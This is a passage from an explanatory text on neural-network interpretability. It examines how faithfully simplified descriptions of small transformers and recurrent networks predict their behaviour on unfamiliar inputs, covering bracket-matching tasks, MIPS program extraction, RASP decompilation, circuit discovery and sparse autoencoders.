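The rest of the network stayed the same, so none of these versions is a readable model in the sense of the first section. They test a common step in interpreting networks. A researcher who plots the main directions and sees positions grouped by depth may conclude that the network matches brackets by depth. That conclusion assumes that the discarded directions don't matter.

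### Where the simplified versions failed

The simplified network kept only four of the 32 dimensions. It made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar structures but often disagreed with it on unseen ones. The original was almost always right on the unseen structures, so nearly every disagreement was a mistake by the simplified version. Anyone who judged the original by the simplified version would therefore have underestimated it. Clustering had the same problem.

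An ordinary random test split would also have exposed this loss of fidelity. When Friedman and colleagues drew new strings at random from the same source as the training data, almost all had unseen structures, and the results were nearly identical to those for long unseen structures. Long structures hardly ever repeat, because forty brackets can open and close in more than six billion orders, if we ignore the limit on depth. The familiar structures were therefore all short, and the test on them was unusually easy. Only the depth test is clearly out-of-distribution.

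The simplified version that gives all its attention to one position was slightly more accurate than the original on more deeply nested brackets, and it worked well on every other test. The original sometimes gave the right bracket more attention than any other position but still answered wrongly, because the other positions also affected its prediction. Suppose the original gives 40% of its attention to the correct `[` and 30% to each of two earlier `(` brackets. The two `(` brackets together get 60%, so it favours `)`, while the simplified version uses only the `[` and correctly predicts `]`.

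This makes the simplified version more accurate but less faithful to the network. A safety engineer who tested the simplified version would expect the network to handle some deeply nested strings on which it fails. The halo formula in the dark matter section had the same problem.

When simplified to eight dimensions, the network did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the original handled well. At shallower depths, both versions tended to make the same kind of mistake, attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Their queries and keys strongly encode whether the depth is odd or even, so brackets two levels apart have similar encodings. Beyond depth ten, the two versions made different mistakes. The simplified version could therefore explain some of the original's errors at familiar depths, but not its errors at new ones.

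Friedman and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, they chose the directions using strings no deeper than ten, and the network may use other directions to tell greater depths apart. Second, the method discards directions that contribute little to the overall variation, but such directions can matter a lot for rare cases, even ones included in the sample. Refitting on deeper strings would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second.

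### Code in unfamiliar programming languages

The researchers repeated the test on larger transformers that predict the next character of code. They trained these on about 202,000 Java functions and tested them on new Java functions and on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Each transformer had 16 attention heads, and the researchers simplified one head at a time.

The comparison included only characters that the original network predicted correctly. The simplified versions agreed with the original more often on Java than on the other languages. This gap was statistically significant at every level of simplification, although the test compared only three trained networks. Java functions with more deeply nested brackets than those in training produced no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding code often shows which bracket comes next.

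Simplification hurt predictions most when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. If a function defines `totalPrice` and later contains `totalP`, the network can find the earlier name and copy the next letter. One attention head seems to do much of this copying. After the researchers cut its queries and keys from 64 dimensions to 16, the network kept 75% of its correct predictions for repeated words in Java, and as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. The drops were smaller for spaces and keywords such as `return`, probably because the last few characters are often enough to predict them.

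In a further experiment, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into commands. Simplification caused no noticeable gap when the instructions combined a known verb in new ways, and a small one when the sequences were longer than in training. A simplified description can therefore stay accurate on unfamiliar data, but we can't tell from a good score on familiar data which changes will make it inaccurate.

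### Turning a recurrent network into Python

A description of a network can generalise much better if it captures the whole algorithm instead of approximating one layer. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that converts small recurrent networks into Python programs in four steps.

1. Search for the smallest recurrent network that gets every test answer right.
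2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that computes the same thing, and round any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. Record the network's memory after each item in the input list, sort these records into clusters, and label each cluster with bits or whole numbers.
4. Write out tables of how the labels change and what the network outputs, find short formulas that reproduce the tables, and put them into a Python loop.

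In the network that adds binary numbers, the memory formed four tight clusters. Two bits are enough to label them, and MIPS tries all 24 ways of doing so and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Here the bits turned out to be the current digit of the answer and the carry, as in addition on paper. With clearer names, the core of the program is:

```
for each pair of digits c and d:
    answer digit = carry XOR c XOR d
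    carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, else 0
```

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. If both digits and the carry are 1, the program writes 1 and carries 1.

Exact recovery was possible because the inputs were bits or whole numbers and the memory took only discrete values. Replacing a tight cluster with a label discards only noise, whereas cutting 32 dimensions to four can discard information that the network uses. If the tables are correct, the same rule applies at every step of a list of any length. Michaud and colleagues used a verification tool, Dafny, to prove that the addition program is correct for all binary numbers. The proof covers only the program, so the network might still go wrong on very long inputs if small errors build up in its memory.

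MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of the 62 tasks that the researchers' networks had learned perfectly. The language model GPT-4 Turbo, given short example lists and three attempts, solved 30 tasks, and MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not. MIPS sometimes failed because noise put a few wrong entries in the tables. It also failed when a network stored information as a continuous quantity, as in tasks about which number occurs most often. Neither MIPS nor GPT-4 Turbo solved the task of checking whether brackets are balanced.

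### A bracket program from a transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, have since extracted a readable bracket program from an ordinary small transformer. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble those of a transformer. Their method translates the network into a RASP program, then removes the parts that hardly affect the output. A network that finds the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16 million lines, three of which were enough.

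Their bracket program handles a single type of bracket with a depth of up to four. At each point it lists the symbols that may come next, using the shares of `(`, `)` and a start symbol in the string so far:

```
allow "("     if share of "(" − share of ")" < 4 × share of start symbol
allow ")"     if share of "(" > share of ")"
allow the end if the two shares are equal
```

The start symbol occurs once, so comparing shares amounts to counting brackets. After `(()`, the share of `(` is 50%, and `)` and the start symbol have 25% each, so the program allows either bracket next but not the end. Counting would not be enough with 20 types of bracket, because the network would also have to track which type to close.

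The researchers trained networks on inputs shorter than 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. An extraction counted as successful if the program matched the network's predictions throughout at least 90% of inputs.

| Kind of task | Network coped with longer inputs | Network did not cope |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 of 8 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 9 of 14 extracted | 0 of 3 extracted |

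This fits the idea that networks generalise to longer inputs when they have learned a short program. But a failed extraction is only weak evidence that a network won't generalise, because five of the eight failures on formal languages involved networks that did. The study also doesn't repeat the 2024 bracket test, since the researchers fitted their programs on inputs of up to 150 symbols and measured fidelity on the same lengths. To test whether such programs predict a network's behaviour on unfamiliar data, researchers could extract a program using only short inputs and compare it with the network on long ones.

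### Circuits and features on new inputs

Nobody has extracted a short program for a whole language model. Researchers more often look for circuits, such as those in the sparse transformers described in the text section. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tests whether a circuit for one version of a task also works for another. A circuit scores 1 if it alone favours the right answer as strongly as the full network does, and 0 if it does no better than a network with everything switched off.

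In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and then must output what one of the boxes contains. A circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Among 136 pairs of task versions, drawn from four tasks and three language models, both circuits worked on each other's version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven.

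A circuit can score well even when it combines parts of different mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with the box task, they got one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined parts of two different mechanisms, which could not be seen from its scores alone.

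Similar problems affect sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal values as combinations of a few features at a time. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, argue that new kinds of input rotate the directions that the network mainly uses, while the autoencoder's features keep their original directions. In the simplest case, with one direction each, the description loses 3% of the squared signal when the two are 10° apart and 25% when they are 30° apart. This resembles the first explanation for the bracket results.

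Their remedy is to rotate the features to fit an unlabelled sample of the new data. They report that this works at least as well as retraining on the new data. It helps explain a network after conditions have changed, but not predict its behaviour before the new inputs are seen. For image networks, *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead drops components that are sensitive to changes in the data. On most of the altered image sets it tested, repeating the search found circuits closer to the original ones than the standard method did.

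### Predicting behaviour from the inside

Fidelity on familiar data sometimes cannot distinguish between networks that will behave differently on new data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets as acceptable or not. In the training data, a string was either properly balanced or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by counting the brackets or by checking their order. Only new strings such as `())(`, with equal numbers in the wrong order, reveal which rule it follows.

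All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, so the rule "accept if there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets" matched almost all of their answers there. On the new strings, some networks followed this rule and others checked the order of the brackets. A few accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. These networks can't have used that rule on familiar strings, because it would have wrongly accepted half of the unacceptable ones.

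The researchers could often predict a network's rule from its attention on familiar strings. The most common type of head picked out the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones so far, and networks with such a head usually checked the order of new strings too. But many of these networks became better at rejecting wrongly ordered strings when the researchers forced all heads to spread their attention evenly. In those networks, the attention pattern that helped predict the rule had also made them worse at applying it.

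This is a problem for a standard interpretability test, which disables a component and measures how much performance drops. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues could check their predictions because they had hundreds of networks trained on the same simple task, but someone studying a single large language model has no such set of networks to learn from.

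Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, got more encouraging results from interventions on a single large model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They predicted whether its answers would be right on tasks for which researchers already knew some of the model's internal steps. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies within a given range. To make a prediction, they take the internal values that represent one of these steps for a new question and insert them into the model while it answers familiar questions. If the model then responds as the known steps imply, its answer to the new question is probably right.

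The table compares this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values without regard to what those values do. The scores are AUCs for telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Price questions | Probe | Inserting internal values |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar format | 0.955 | 0.907 |
| Different currency format | 0.627 | 0.856 |

The probe was better on familiar questions but much worse after a change as small as the currency format. Inserting internal values gave the best predictions in eight of ten tests on altered questions, but this advantage depends on knowing the steps the model takes to find its answers. On familiar exam questions from many subjects, where the researchers knew little about those steps, the method did no better than the model's own confidence.
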